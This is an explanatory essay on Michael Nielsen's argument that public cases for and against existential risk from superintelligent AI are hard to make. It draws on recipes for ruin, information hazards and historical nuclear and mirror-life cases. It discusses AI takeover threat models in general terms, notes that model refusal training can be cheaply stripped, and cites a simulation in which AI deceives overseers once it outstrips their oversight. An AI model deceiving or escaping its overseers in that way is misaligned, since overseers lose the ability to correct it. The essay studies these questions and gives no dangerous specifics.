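# Michael Nielsen on why public arguments about existential risk from AI rarely convince

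## Who Michael Nielsen is and what danger the 2023 notes describe

Existential risk from artificial superintelligence is the possibility that machines far more capable than people will cause human extinction or some equally final catastrophe. Well-informed people disagree sharply about how plausible this is. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen proposed that this disagreement comes partly from the nature of the problem itself. He describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue strongly in public either that the danger is real or that it is not.

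### Nielsen and the notes

Nielsen started out as a physicist. According to the Astera Institute's profile *Michael Nielsen*, he took one of the first doctorates in quantum information science and co-wrote the standard text on quantum computing, and in 2007 he gave up a tenured research post to work on open science. Between 2011 and 2015 he concentrated on AI and wrote an introductory book on neural networks, the layered statistical models behind current AI systems. In the interview *Michael Nielsen* (2022), he told the Caltech historian David Zierler that this work was "just a hobby, albeit a fairly serious hobby", and that he had written the book by accident, from notes for talks to friends.

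In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, later a founder of Anthropic, credit his book with helping to bring them into the field. Nielsen attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement with the company. Existential risk was only one of his reasons, since he thought it was still some way off. Over the following years his doubts grew into what he calls a personal crisis, during which he considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist or taking the book offline (*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen, 2024). He wrote the 2023 notes at the Astera Institute, a non-profit research organisation founded by the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb. The institute now lists him as "Resident Emeritus".

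Nielsen had meant to spend a few weeks working out what he thought about the risk, but it took months. He wrote the notes as an imagined interview, using questions that many people had asked him in conversation. He had first tried a conventional essay, but gave it up because essays and papers "imply more confidence than warranted" on this subject. He says he believes in the risk and thinks it is large enough to take very seriously, but has no strong view of its size beyond that. He refuses to give a "probability of doom" because, he says, the outcome depends on what people choose to do, and he had heard employees of AI companies quote such numbers as if their own choices didn't affect the odds. He also writes that he doubts arguments like his own "will change anyone's mind."

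Nielsen grew up worrying about the ozone hole, overpopulation and nuclear war, and later noticed that several of the worst predictions had failed, often because of solutions that few people had foreseen. For decades he expected the worry about AI to be resolved in a similar way, but by 2023 he thought the problem was getting rapidly worse. He also expected AI to bring enormous benefits, on the scale of the polio vaccine or larger, and acknowledged that slowing it down could deprive humanity of a great deal if the fears were wrong.

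In 2024, Nielsen settled on defining artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes tasks where "better" has no clear meaning and tasks, like noughts and crosses, that people already do almost as well as possible. The definition does not imply that today's language models are either close to ASI or far from it.

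The term existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes an existential catastrophe in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent blighting of our future potential". Nielsen, who shortens the term to "xrisk", uses it more loosely. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he includes disasters that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, because these could set off wars and collapses that kill the survivors. The looser usage makes his position easier to defend, because a technology that could kill a billion people might still be unable to kill everyone.

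### Power, whoever holds it

Most writing about ASI and extinction concerns loss of control, where an ASI pursues its own goals and humans cannot stop it. The ASI could cause extinction without malice, which Nielsen compares to humans wiping out many species simply because it was convenient. He finds the scenario plausible but thinks it gets far too much of the attention.

He gives his reason in a footnote to the 2023 notes. If a rogue machine could use some capability to take over the world, then a person with an obedient machine could probably use the same capability, or one like it, to do terrible damage. Nielsen therefore focuses on how much power the system confers, "either to its user, or to itself". A perfectly obedient ASI would still be dangerous if it took orders from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that carried out chemical attacks in the 1990s. He also thinks the emphasis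 on rogue machines has distorted the debate, because people who cannot believe in a machine takeover then dismiss existential risk altogether.

The step from machine to user holds for means but is weaker for motive, since very few people want to end the world. Nielsen replies that a few do, and that many more want to dominate others, which could drive rivals to build up destructive power that none of them intends to use fully.

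Nielsen's argument rests on the claim that any deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and destructive ends. His usual example is quantum mechanics, which helped to produce semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. He cannot see how anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. He expects ASI to be dual use too. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove that training cheaply or build a model without it. It is less certain how far the claim about knowledge generalises. Nielsen concedes that it rests on a heuristic (whoever can turn a dial one way for good can often turn it the other way for ill), and that only experience can show whether deeper understanding yields more good than harm in our universe.

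Bostrom had already stated the worry in general terms. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that the urn contains one. Bostrom's more careful version is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means roughly the world as it is, in which police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act, states have no dependable way to solve problems that require them to cooperate, and human motives vary so widely that somebody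 would destroy civilization even at great personal cost.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade, or anything as bad. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as open and does not try to prove it, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The hypothesis does not depend on AI. Nielsen brings in ASI because it would speed up the drawing of balls, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred. On this view, loss of control is one special case, in which the ASI itself is the black ball.

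### The oracle questions

To find out what people believe about black balls, Nielsen asks them to set AI aside and imagine questioning an all-knowing oracle. Could a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare, following simple instructions and arousing no suspicion, build a device that would destroy the world? If $10,000 is too little, what is the minimum? He calls such a procedure a recipe for ruin. In 2024 he defined it more fully as a simple, inexpensive recipe that would do catastrophic damage to humanity and that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow. No one knows of such a recipe today.

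Nielsen then turns to smaller systems. He asks whether some arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons would destroy the world, and whether some state of a single electron would. When he asked on Twitter what would happen if an electron with an energy of 10<sup>60</sup> electron volts struck the Earth, even people with relevant expertise in physics disagreed. Such an electron seems a bit of a cheat, so he limits the energy to a million electron volts, a tiny amount.

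Nielsen uses ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, to answer the common objection that great destruction takes great energy. Ice-nine is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any ordinary water it touches into more ice-nine. One crystal dropped in the sea would freeze the oceans, though the person who dropped it would supply almost none of the energy. A better objection is that if such a crystal were possible, random collisions in the oceans would have produced one long ago. Nielsen accepts this as a reason not to expect ice-nine to form by accident in the next thousand years, but it is a much weaker reason to think that nobody could design it. Random collisions have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, and a designer who understood water would not search at random.

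He adds two cases from the real world. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that gave off oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. The second case is fire, which feeds itself and can burn an area the size of a country, and which would sound ludicrous to anyone who had never seen it. With much more oxygen in the air, fire might come close to being a recipe for ruin. The three examples show that "it would take too much energy" and "it would have happened already" are poor grounds for ruling out such a recipe. They don't show that one exists, since one example is fiction, another was very slow, and people have learned to live with the third.

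The oracle is meant to separate two questions, the first of which is whether a recipe exists. That question concerns physics and present human abilities, so a person can think about it without assuming a machine has godlike powers. Nielsen soon decided that he had put it too simply. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published three months after the first notes, Nielsen (2023) points out that the answer also depends on circumstances. For example, a disease that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that has immunity.

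The second question is whether an ASI could find a recipe if there were one. It might not, because some problems may be too hard even for an ASI, and some discoveries need expensive equipment, as the Higgs boson needed a giant particle accelerator. Others need experiments because they depend on accidents of history. Theory alone would not reveal that human bodies use DNA, since evolution might have gone otherwise. Nielsen expects an ASI to do best where people already have very accurate theories but have not worked out all their consequences. He was "extremely concerned" that recipes exist and that a near-future ASI could discover them, a concern he describes as an intuition.

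Someone who shares the intuition can then hope only that safeguards will keep the recipe from every human user, or that no one who obtains it will be willing and able to use it. Any one of the four barriers would be enough if it held, but Nielsen strongly doubts all of them.

Many of the people Nielsen talked to could not conceive of a recipe for ruin, while quite a few scientists with a long view of technology found the idea plausible. A third group did not want to think about it at all. Nielsen treats the idea's plausibility as a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

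A doubter might reasonably ask to see a recipe for ruin, or at least an outline of one, but this is the kind of danger that is least safe to describe. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Detailed data can be hazardous, and so can a bare idea if a capable person could fill in the rest. Even drawing attention to published information can add to the risk, because it can show an attacker where to look. A recipe for ruin would be an extreme case, because it is by definition inexpensive and easy to carry out, and so the description is most of what a would-be destroyer lacks.

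Bostrom illustrates the bind with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. If a bomb had turned out to need only ordinary materials, few colleagues would have stopped publishing unless Szilard explained his reasons, and explaining them would have spread the secret. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he is tempted to prove that a recipe for ruin is possible, but he writes that "we ought to resist".

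### Why the experts stay divided

As a teenager, Nielsen recoiled from time dilation, the prediction of relativity that a moving clock runs slow compared with one at rest. He came to accept it because too many facts made no sense without it. By his account, physicists settled the question "with remarkable speed", and only cranks dispute it now. He asks his readers to imagine that physicists had instead split into a tribe that believed in time dilation and a tribe that did not. AI experts looked that way to him in 2023, and in February 2026 he still wrote of "intense disagreement between well-informed people".

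The comparison is harsh on the AI experts, because physicists could compare clocks, whereas nobody has an ASI to examine. Nielsen himself offers a closer parallel, the foundations of quantum mechanics, where extraordinarily capable people still struggle to make progress on what happens in a measurement.

In the debate over ASI, Nielsen saw people change their minds about small things but hardly ever about large ones. He thought that someone who starts out alarmed, or with a strong feeling that there is little risk, will move only if their friends do. He acknowledged that many people gradually become more worried, but attributed this to the subject becoming more concrete rather than to decisive evidence. He concluded that many people pick a side by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". This was his impression from reading and conversation, not the result of a survey.

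Nielsen says he does not mean this as an insult. When the arguments on both sides are weak, it is often sensible to rely on people you trust, and he thought both sides were weak here. In his view, those who warned of extinction had plausible stories but lacked the well-tested models they needed. He could find no work dismissing the danger that was as deep as the best books warning of it. At first he blamed the people doing the work ("rather snottily", he admits), but he came to think that the question was intrinsically hard to argue about. The three persuasion paradoxes are his attempt to explain why.

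## The three persuasion paradoxes and how well each holds

### Detail that adds to the danger

The most direct way to show that something could end humanity is to describe step by step how it would happen. The first paradox in the 2023 notes is that every improvement in such a description also makes the catastrophe easier to bring about. Nielsen compares this to a boss asking you to make the case for your own dismissal, which is "a very good time to exhibit strategic incompetence". He uses the example of an antimatter bomb. Working instructions that let almost anyone build one cheaply would be a much better argument for existential risk than saying that an ASI might one day come up with some, but they would themselves be a disaster. Even showing that antimatter is a little easier to make than people had thought would both strengthen the case and help a bomb-maker.

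So the public argument stays vague, and critics dismiss it for that. Nielsen had heard an AI investor complain that "The doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". He understood the frustration but called the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve", since an answer detailed enough to satisfy the investor might also be detailed enough for someone to carry out. He later followed the same reasoning when he published the text of his 2026 talk, cutting a section on particular viruses although everything in it was already public. He wrote that critics could call such a discussion too vague if he omitted the details and irresponsible if he included them, but that omitting them was the better choice.

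The paradox is strongest for recipes for ruin and weakens as the path becomes more expensive. A full account of how an asteroid would kill everyone does not help anyone cause an impact. Describing loss of control in detail can be dangerous even though the machine, not the reader, would carry out the plan, because a good description of the rogue ASI's method would also be useful to a person with an obedient ASI.

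How much detail an argument needs also matters. The investor asked to be convinced, which may take less detail than a set of instructions. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that fully autonomous military hacking systems could cause a catastrophe, and go through an imaginary operation stage by stage. They name the kinds of component such a system would need but supply no working code, yet they still add a footnote discouraging independent researchers from using the outline to build their own "at home". The footnote is half a joke, but it makes sense only if the paradox has some force.

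The audience can also be narrower than the public. In 2024 Nielsen contrasted the case for ASI risk with Szilard and Albert Einstein's approach to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. They gave him detailed claims about the physics, German trade policy and what American institutions should do. A commenter on *Where's the foom?*, a forum post about the lack of formal risk assessments for AI, points to software security's norms of "responsible disclosure", under which people who find a flaw report it to whoever maintains the software. That works because the maintainer can repair the flaw. A recipe for ruin would rely on the laws of physics, which nobody can change, so a government told of one privately could at best keep it secret and prepare defences. If the defences were expensive, voters would have to pay for them without seeing the evidence.

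### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Nielsen's second paradox is that a strong enough argument for existential risk will probably change what people do, and so avert the harm. If someone had published a convincing argument in the late 1930s or early 1940s that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. His real-world example is climate change. In recent years renewable energy use has typically grown by about 15 per cent a year, and fossil fuel use by a few per cent at most. He attributes part of the difference to fear of warming.

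All this may be true without making anyone harder to persuade. In the atmosphere example, the argument averts the danger because people believe it. Persuasion becomes harder afterwards, when the disaster has not happened and onlookers cannot easily tell whether the warning worked or was wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares fears of AI with earlier fears of overpopulation and global warming, notes that civilization is still standing, and concludes that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. The essay grants that each prediction should be considered on its own reasoning. Counting failed predictions groups together different kinds of cases. The ozone hole stopped being a crisis largely because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Cities, birth control and better farming did most to defuse the "population bomb", and it is hard to say how much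 of that the warnings brought about.

In 1946, before anyone had built a thermonuclear bomb, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied whether exploding one would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They concluded that it would not. An argument about the end of the world can therefore be good enough to settle the matter in advance. But such an argument gets tested only if its conclusion is reassuring. States went on to explode thermonuclear bombs, and the air did not burn. If the physicists had concluded that the air would ignite, and people had believed them, nobody would have exploded the bombs and the prediction would have remained untested.

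Calculations can be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one ingredient would behave. Nielsen writes that he is glad they made their mistake in this calculation rather than in another.

A conditional forecast largely answers the second paradox. "If we go on as we are, this will happen" remains a fair prediction even if people hear it and do something else. Climate scientists make forecasts of this kind when they give different projections for different assumptions about emissions. Nielsen does too, in a footnote, when he puts ASI a few years to a few decades away, assuming no major wars or other disasters, no especially restrictive policies and no great change of attitude among the people in charge of the technology. Still, once people change course, nobody can observe where the old course would have led.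 Climate forecasters can at least compare their models with the warming so far, while people who forecast what an ASI would do have no comparable measurements.

The same point explains much of Nielsen's dislike of "probability of doom". He calls the phrase a conceptual hazard, meaning an idea whose mere use can lead to mistakes, and thinks it serves mainly as marketing. The number combines how dangerous the technology is with how people will respond to it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is certain on the present course, but that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of changing course and escaping, has a probability of doom of 10 per cent. So does someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent and thinks nothing anybody does will alter it. They disagree about how dangerous the present course is and whether changing it would help, which are the questions that matter for policy.

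Nielsen says that arguments for the risk can both create it and avert it, because what people do depends on what they understand. The two effects also work through different people. A published recipe is dangerous because a few people would follow it, while a published warning helps by informing the many who wouldn't.

### Paths that people cannot foresee

Nielsen wrote in 2023 that any path to extinction that people can describe in detail, by definition, "doesn't require superhuman intelligence". Novelists face the same limit when they write characters much cleverer than themselves. Nielsen quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who called it "an opaque wall across the future". Because of this third paradox, a sceptic can object whether or not someone warning about ASI describes a path. The sceptic can say that a described path has nothing specially to do with ASI, or that without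 one there is nothing to answer.

Nielsen adds that the wall is not completely opaque, because some limits apply to any machine. An ASI will not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. Unless something very unexpected turns up, it will not solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every possible computer program whether it will ever stop. He also thought it would not solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. These are puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find, and solving them in polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size.

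Some items on this list are better established than others. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve the halting problem, but they have only conjectured that no efficient algorithm can solve NP-complete problems (the open P versus NP question). The first limit is therefore a safer basis for forecasts about ASI.

NP-complete problems also show a weakness in Nielsen's first wording of the paradox, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. People can often describe, check and even improve something they had failed to discover. They can also describe things they could never do, such as holding a million separate conversations at once. In December 2024 Nielsen added the words "to discover", so the claim became that a path we can presently describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence to discover. This version is close to a tautology, since anyone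 who works out a path unaided has discovered it with human intelligence, but it no longer implies that the path could be carried out without an ASI.

Nielsen also reversed the order in the restatement, putting the undiscovered path first and dangerous detail last. He wrote that the paradoxes, "especially the first", make it harder to reason about ASI as one would about other risks. He softened the point about dangerous detail. In 2023 he had said that any progress in describing a path creates risk, but in 2024 he said only that most people hesitate, "naturally and wisely", to develop or share such scenarios.

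Nielsen was right to shift the emphasis from secrecy to ignorance, since people can tell a secret to a trusted listener but can't describe a danger they don't know about. But the revised claim shows only that any list of dangers people draw up will be incomplete, which is less than its new prominence suggests. People can still argue that the dangers already on the list are bad enough, or that an ASI would make them cheaper and quicker to bring about. Nielsen's own worry about acceleration requires little more than that.

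José Luis Ricón deliberately takes this route in *Set Sail For Fail?*, a post on his blog Nintil. He assumes a machine that cannot invent advanced nanotechnology, make itself much cleverer, or manipulate people better than the best human con artist. He asks readers to picture a company like Google whose staff share thoughts by telepathy, remember as much as they like, and think 100 times faster than normal. He believes such an entity could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time. Only its speed, memory and coordination are superhuman, and the scenario gives readers no method to copy.

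When asked how AI would cause extinction, those who warn of it often answer with a chess analogy. An ordinary player facing Magnus Carlsen can be almost certain of losing without being able to say which moves will decide the game, since anyone who could would play as well as Carlsen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on extinction by AI, coined the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination of a predictable result and unpredictable means. Ricón explains it with the Go program AlphaGo and adds that Vinge himself did not believe a version of it.

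The analogy correctly shows that not knowing how an opponent would beat you is no reason to expect to win. A sceptic can accept that and still deny that people and an ASI would be opponents, or that they would start with equal pieces, since people begin with the factories, the armies and the power supply. Carlsen also has a long record of games, and no ASI has one. Above all, the sceptic can deny that a better player can always win this game. Even a perfect machine only draws against a careful child at noughts and crosses, which Nielsen leaves out of his definition of ASI. And as Ricón points out, a machine of any intelligence will guess the toss of a fair coin only half the time. The dispute is over whether destroying humanity resembles chess, noughts and crosses or a coin toss, and the analogy assumes that it resembles chess.

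Ricón supports this by arguing that people today roughly know the laws of physics, and so can foresee the main steps that a hostile machine would take, even if the details surprised them. In an example usually used to argue the opposite, someone in the tenth century, asked to list every way to cool a room, would never have thought of air conditioning. Ricón replies that air conditioning depends on physics unknown at the time. He makes an exception for software, where he expects unpleasant surprises to continue.

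However, we can know the laws of physics without knowing much of what follows from them. Nielsen observes that physicists still could not, as far as he knew, derive the ordinary equations of flowing water from quantum mechanics, and that public-key cryptography was implicit in existing ideas about computation before anyone thought of it. Ricón's argument probably rules out magic, but it is less reassuring about unwelcome consequences of physics that everyone already accepts.

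### What silence is worth

Nielsen mostly presents the paradoxes as obstacles to arguing for the risk, but he says in a footnote that they also obstruct the case against it. "You don't have any detailed, concrete scenarios" is a reasonable objection to predictions of many dangers, such as a meteor strike or a natural pandemic. But people who take the danger of ASI seriously have reasons to keep scenarios to themselves, so the lack of public scenarios is weaker evidence of safety.

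How much weaker depends on how likely the silence would be if the risk were real. The following numbers are illustrative and not Nielsen's. Suppose the prior estimate is 10 per cent, so the risk is real in 100 of 1,000 imaginary worlds. In the 900 safe worlds, nobody publishes a convincing path to extinction, because there is none. Suppose also that discretion and ignorance together prevent publication in 90 of the 100 dangerous worlds. An observer who sees only silence is then in one of 990 worlds, of which 90 are dangerous, so the estimate falls from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent.

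The silence would be much stronger evidence against danger if the threat were a meteor strike. Astronomers would have every reason to publish, so perhaps only 20 of the 100 dangerous worlds would be silent. The estimate would then fall to 20 in 920, or about 2 per cent.

The estimate depends on the nine-in-ten chance of silence in a dangerous world, which a sceptic need not accept. People who fear ASI have written a great deal, including scenarios, and not all of them are discreet. If the chance of silence were only even, the estimate would fall to about 5 per cent. There are also more ordinary explanations for silence than secrecy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps the steps from hazard to harm, finds fewer concrete scenarios and risk models in discussions of sudden loss of control than one might expect. It links the shortage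 to a focus on prevention, since people who want to stop the machine from being built, or to make sure that it shares human preferences, have little use for an account of what it would do otherwise. That focus makes silence likely whether or not anyone is keeping a secret, so it supports Nielsen's conclusion for a reason unrelated to his paradoxes.

Silence does not raise the estimate above 10 per cent in any of these versions. Someone who is already worried can use the paradoxes to defend that worry, but not as a reason for it. The opposite error is just as easy to make. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes people who argue that AI will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it.

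If missing detail, missing disasters and missing mechanisms can all be excused, it becomes hard to say what would count against the claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that machines built with current methods would end up with alien goals and kill everyone. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about today's systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory that covers only future machines "functionally unfalsifiable". They write that a colleague who brings in homemade biscuits might be plotting to poison the office, but nobody believes it without some specific evidence.

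A commenter on the essay replies that a chain of reasoning about a future machine can be valid before there is anything to measure, and that some behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That defends the use of logic, but the premises still need support. Barnett and colleagues expect that support to come from experience, because they think machines will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, and people can watch for trouble and correct it at each stage. Yudkowsky and Soares think the tests that matter lie across a gap, where no one could recover from a first failure. If capability grows by small steps and the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones, the opaque wall matters much less than Nielsen supposes.

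Nielsen's own position is less open to the charge than theirs, because parts of it can be tested now, such as how much it costs to strip the safeguards from a model or how far AI speeds up discovery. The existence of a recipe for ruin is harder to test, because a discovery could confirm it but no number of failed searches could rule it out.

### The demand for models and concrete cases

In the conversation introduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case. He had asked well-informed people whether there was "any actual mathematical model" of how the world would end, according to the excerpts in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. He had found none for AI despite some 20 years of serious discussion, whereas there were many for COVID and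 climate change that people could inspect and test against data. He also asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal. After a critic strongly criticized the forecasting model behind the AI 2027 scenario, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) that the episode vindicated his call for peer review and formal modelling.

Several people tried to meet this request. One built a small simulation in which machines at first become better aligned with human wishes, then abruptly become less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds humans' ability to oversee them. Cowen reportedly agreed that it was cool, but not actual evidence. Others pointed to a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. Another commenter called the whole exercise a "pretense of knowledge", arguing that nobody knows which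 technical path AI will take or what such machines would want.

The best reply, from a commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge*, concerns what a model can be expected to do. The commenter imagines trying, 10 million years ago, to build a testable model showing that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Predicting the threat would have required a speculative story about the invention of weapons, and that story would have been right. But many other speculative stories would have been wrong, and Cowen could fairly ask how to identify the true one.

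*Where's the foom?* takes the Los Alamos study of atmospheric ignition as its standard. In the discussion of the post, one reader objects that the physicists could do their calculation within an existing science, whereas no general science of intelligence exists. The post's writer replies that Los Alamos had no complete science of society or medicine either, but the physicists modelled one crucial step, and people who fear AI could do the same. This seems right, and Nielsen's paradoxes give little excuse for not trying, because a model of how quickly a system could improve itself, or of when human oversight breaks down, need not contain a recipe for causing harm. Such a model would still lack a well-tested theory on which to base its equations.

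Cowen has also challenged people worried about AI to make predictions that others could invest in. The newsletter Slow Boring replies that the investment advice its author had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", and that following it had been profitable. Such bets test the belief that AI will advance quickly, but they are a poor test of whether it will kill everyone, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

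Ricón wants concrete cases rather than the equations Cowen asks for. He says the standard argument has three steps: people will build very capable machines, the machines will have goals that conflict with human survival, and the machines will win. He found much writing on the first two steps but little on the third, and that little relied on inventions many readers find preposterous. He blames some of the neglect on Vingean uncertainty. If people assume a machine will always find a way to win, they see no point in asking how, so nobody works out which defences would help. His own examples show that a writer can meet much of the demand for concrete cases without publishing anything dangerous.

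Dubber and Lazar similarly complain that most accounts of loss of control are "comparatively vague" and show that a catastrophe is conceivable without telling anyone what to do about it. A government could read them and reasonably decide to wait for clearer signs. Their scenario, which involves military hacking systems, is meant to fill this gap, and it does lead to specific advice, such as keeping manual backups for essential services. But they present it as a danger that would arrive well before superintelligence, using tools that mostly already exist, and their threshold for a catastrophe starts at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. A sceptic about ASI could therefore accept their whole argument without becoming more worried about ASI.

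## What happened when dangers were described in public or withheld

### A hint about a simple bomb

Nielsen discusses in several essays a conversation from the early 1970s between the writer John McPhee and Ted Taylor, whom Nielsen calls America's pre-eminent designer of nuclear weapons. McPhee was profiling Taylor for a book called *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). They visited the World Trade Center in New York and discussed how hard it would be to build a bomb that could knock it down. Taylor said he could not think about it in detail without getting very upset, and that he knew of a design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it".

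McPhee printed the remark. Nielsen reports that it prompted at least two people, the physicist Peter Zimmerman and John Aristotle Phillips, then a Princeton student, to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built either design. In folk tales, saying a demon's true name can be enough to summon it, and Nielsen suspects that recipes for ruin work similarly. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who called nuclear weapons "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". An expert's hint that a simple answer exists makes the problem harder to resist.

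The folk tale slightly simplifies the case. In the same conversation, Taylor said in general terms what a cruder bomb would require, and held back only part of it. The people who worked out designs therefore had more to go on than the claim that a simple one existed, and it is hard to tell how much that claim contributed. No disaster followed. The main obstacle to building a bomb was getting fissile material, which is hard to make and which governments control fairly well. A recipe for ruin would by definition have no such obstacle. Nielsen says that easily made nuclear weapons would not directly be an existential risk, though he fears that if small groups used them, the conflict could escalate into a war between states.

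Zimmerman and Phillips also made Taylor's case better than Taylor had, because a student's plausible bomb design is stronger evidence that the knowledge is within reach than an expert's word. This is the first paradox much as Nielsen describes it, since Taylor withheld exactly what would have convinced a doubter. But anyone willing to take Taylor's word could already conclude, without a design, that the fissile material should be guarded.

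### A private warning to a president

In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Einstein signed it, and an acquaintance took it to Roosevelt that October. Nielsen cites the letter as an example of the detailed argument that people can reasonably demand before they believe in a threat. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee. The letter helped start the work, which went slowly at first, and a British study in 1941 did much to turn it into a full-scale programme.

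Einstein and Szilard's letter to Roosevelt was private, so it did not teach strangers anything. But Roosevelt was one of very few people who could have a bomb built, so the warning was also a proposal. Einstein and Szilard meant it that way, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Later in the war it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, but the American programme continued. According to Nielsen, Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist who left the programme because Germany had stopped.

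Nielsen thinks something similar has happened with AI. In his 2023 notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, he writes that early warnings about AI "seem to have inspired several very power-oriented people" to found what became the leading AI companies. He names no one there, and the claim is an impression, but it is plausible. Leaving out technical detail does not remove this hazard, because anyone who argues that a machine could become powerful enough to overwhelm humanity is also telling ambitious people that it would be worth owning.

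Some people who had access to the private details were not convinced either. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the time, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. He told President Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen uses Leahy to show how absurd the bomb seemed to a competent expert in ordinary explosives. Only a test could settle the matter for someone like Leahy, but people who doubt that an ASI could end civilization cannot safely wait for an equivalent test.

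### Scientists who gave up their own work

The warning about mirror life, published in *Science* in December 2024, looks like the strongest case against the first paradox. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a copy of an ordinary one, built entirely from the opposite forms. Nielsen explains that some scientists think immune defences would fail to recognise such an organism, so it could spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. Until the warning, researchers had been pursuing some of the basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. Many of them then explained the danger in public and abandoned the work.

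With the article, they published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why they expected natural defences to fail and how far anyone was from making such an organism. They thought it was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments, which left time for public discussion before anyone could make one. That discussion continued in 2025 at scientific meetings, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris.

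So people can describe a catastrophe at length in public, and persuade experts, without obviously bringing it closer. That refutes the strong version of the first paradox, in which every improvement in the description helps someone cause the catastrophe. Explaining why an immune system would miss a mirror bacterium does not help much with building one, which is the hard part. A weaker version of the paradox still holds, because anyone with bad intentions could also learn from the article that mirror bacteria might be worth having. The scientists could accept that risk because so few people were close to being able to make mirror bacteria, but they could not have accepted it for something a teenager could make in a month.

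The second paradox fits the case much better. Some of the researchers best placed to make mirror bacteria signed the warning. If they and their colleagues keep to their decision not to make them, nobody will find out whether the bacteria would have been as deadly as feared, and in thirty years a sceptic may list mirror life among the predicted catastrophes that never happened. This did not make the scientists harder to persuade in 2024.

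The mirror life researchers' decision to give up their work was itself persuasive, because even a reader who cannot follow the immunology can see that they dropped research they had chosen and enjoyed. Nielsen says that many prominent people who worry about ASI have made a comparable sacrifice, giving up fortunes in AI for safety work that is merely well paid. The public hears a more confusing message from the leaders of the big AI companies, several of whom have warned of extinction while building the systems they warn about. Mirror life was also a small field with no great fortunes in it, so its researchers gave up far less by stopping than the AI industry would.

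### A warning without the details

In December 2026, two of those companies had to decide how to disclose a danger that their own models had found. Weak encryption could expose bank accounts, private messages and perhaps the control systems of a power grid, though this was not an extinction risk. The companies faced the first paradox in a small and manageable form, because the details that would have shown the public how serious the problem was might also have helped attackers.

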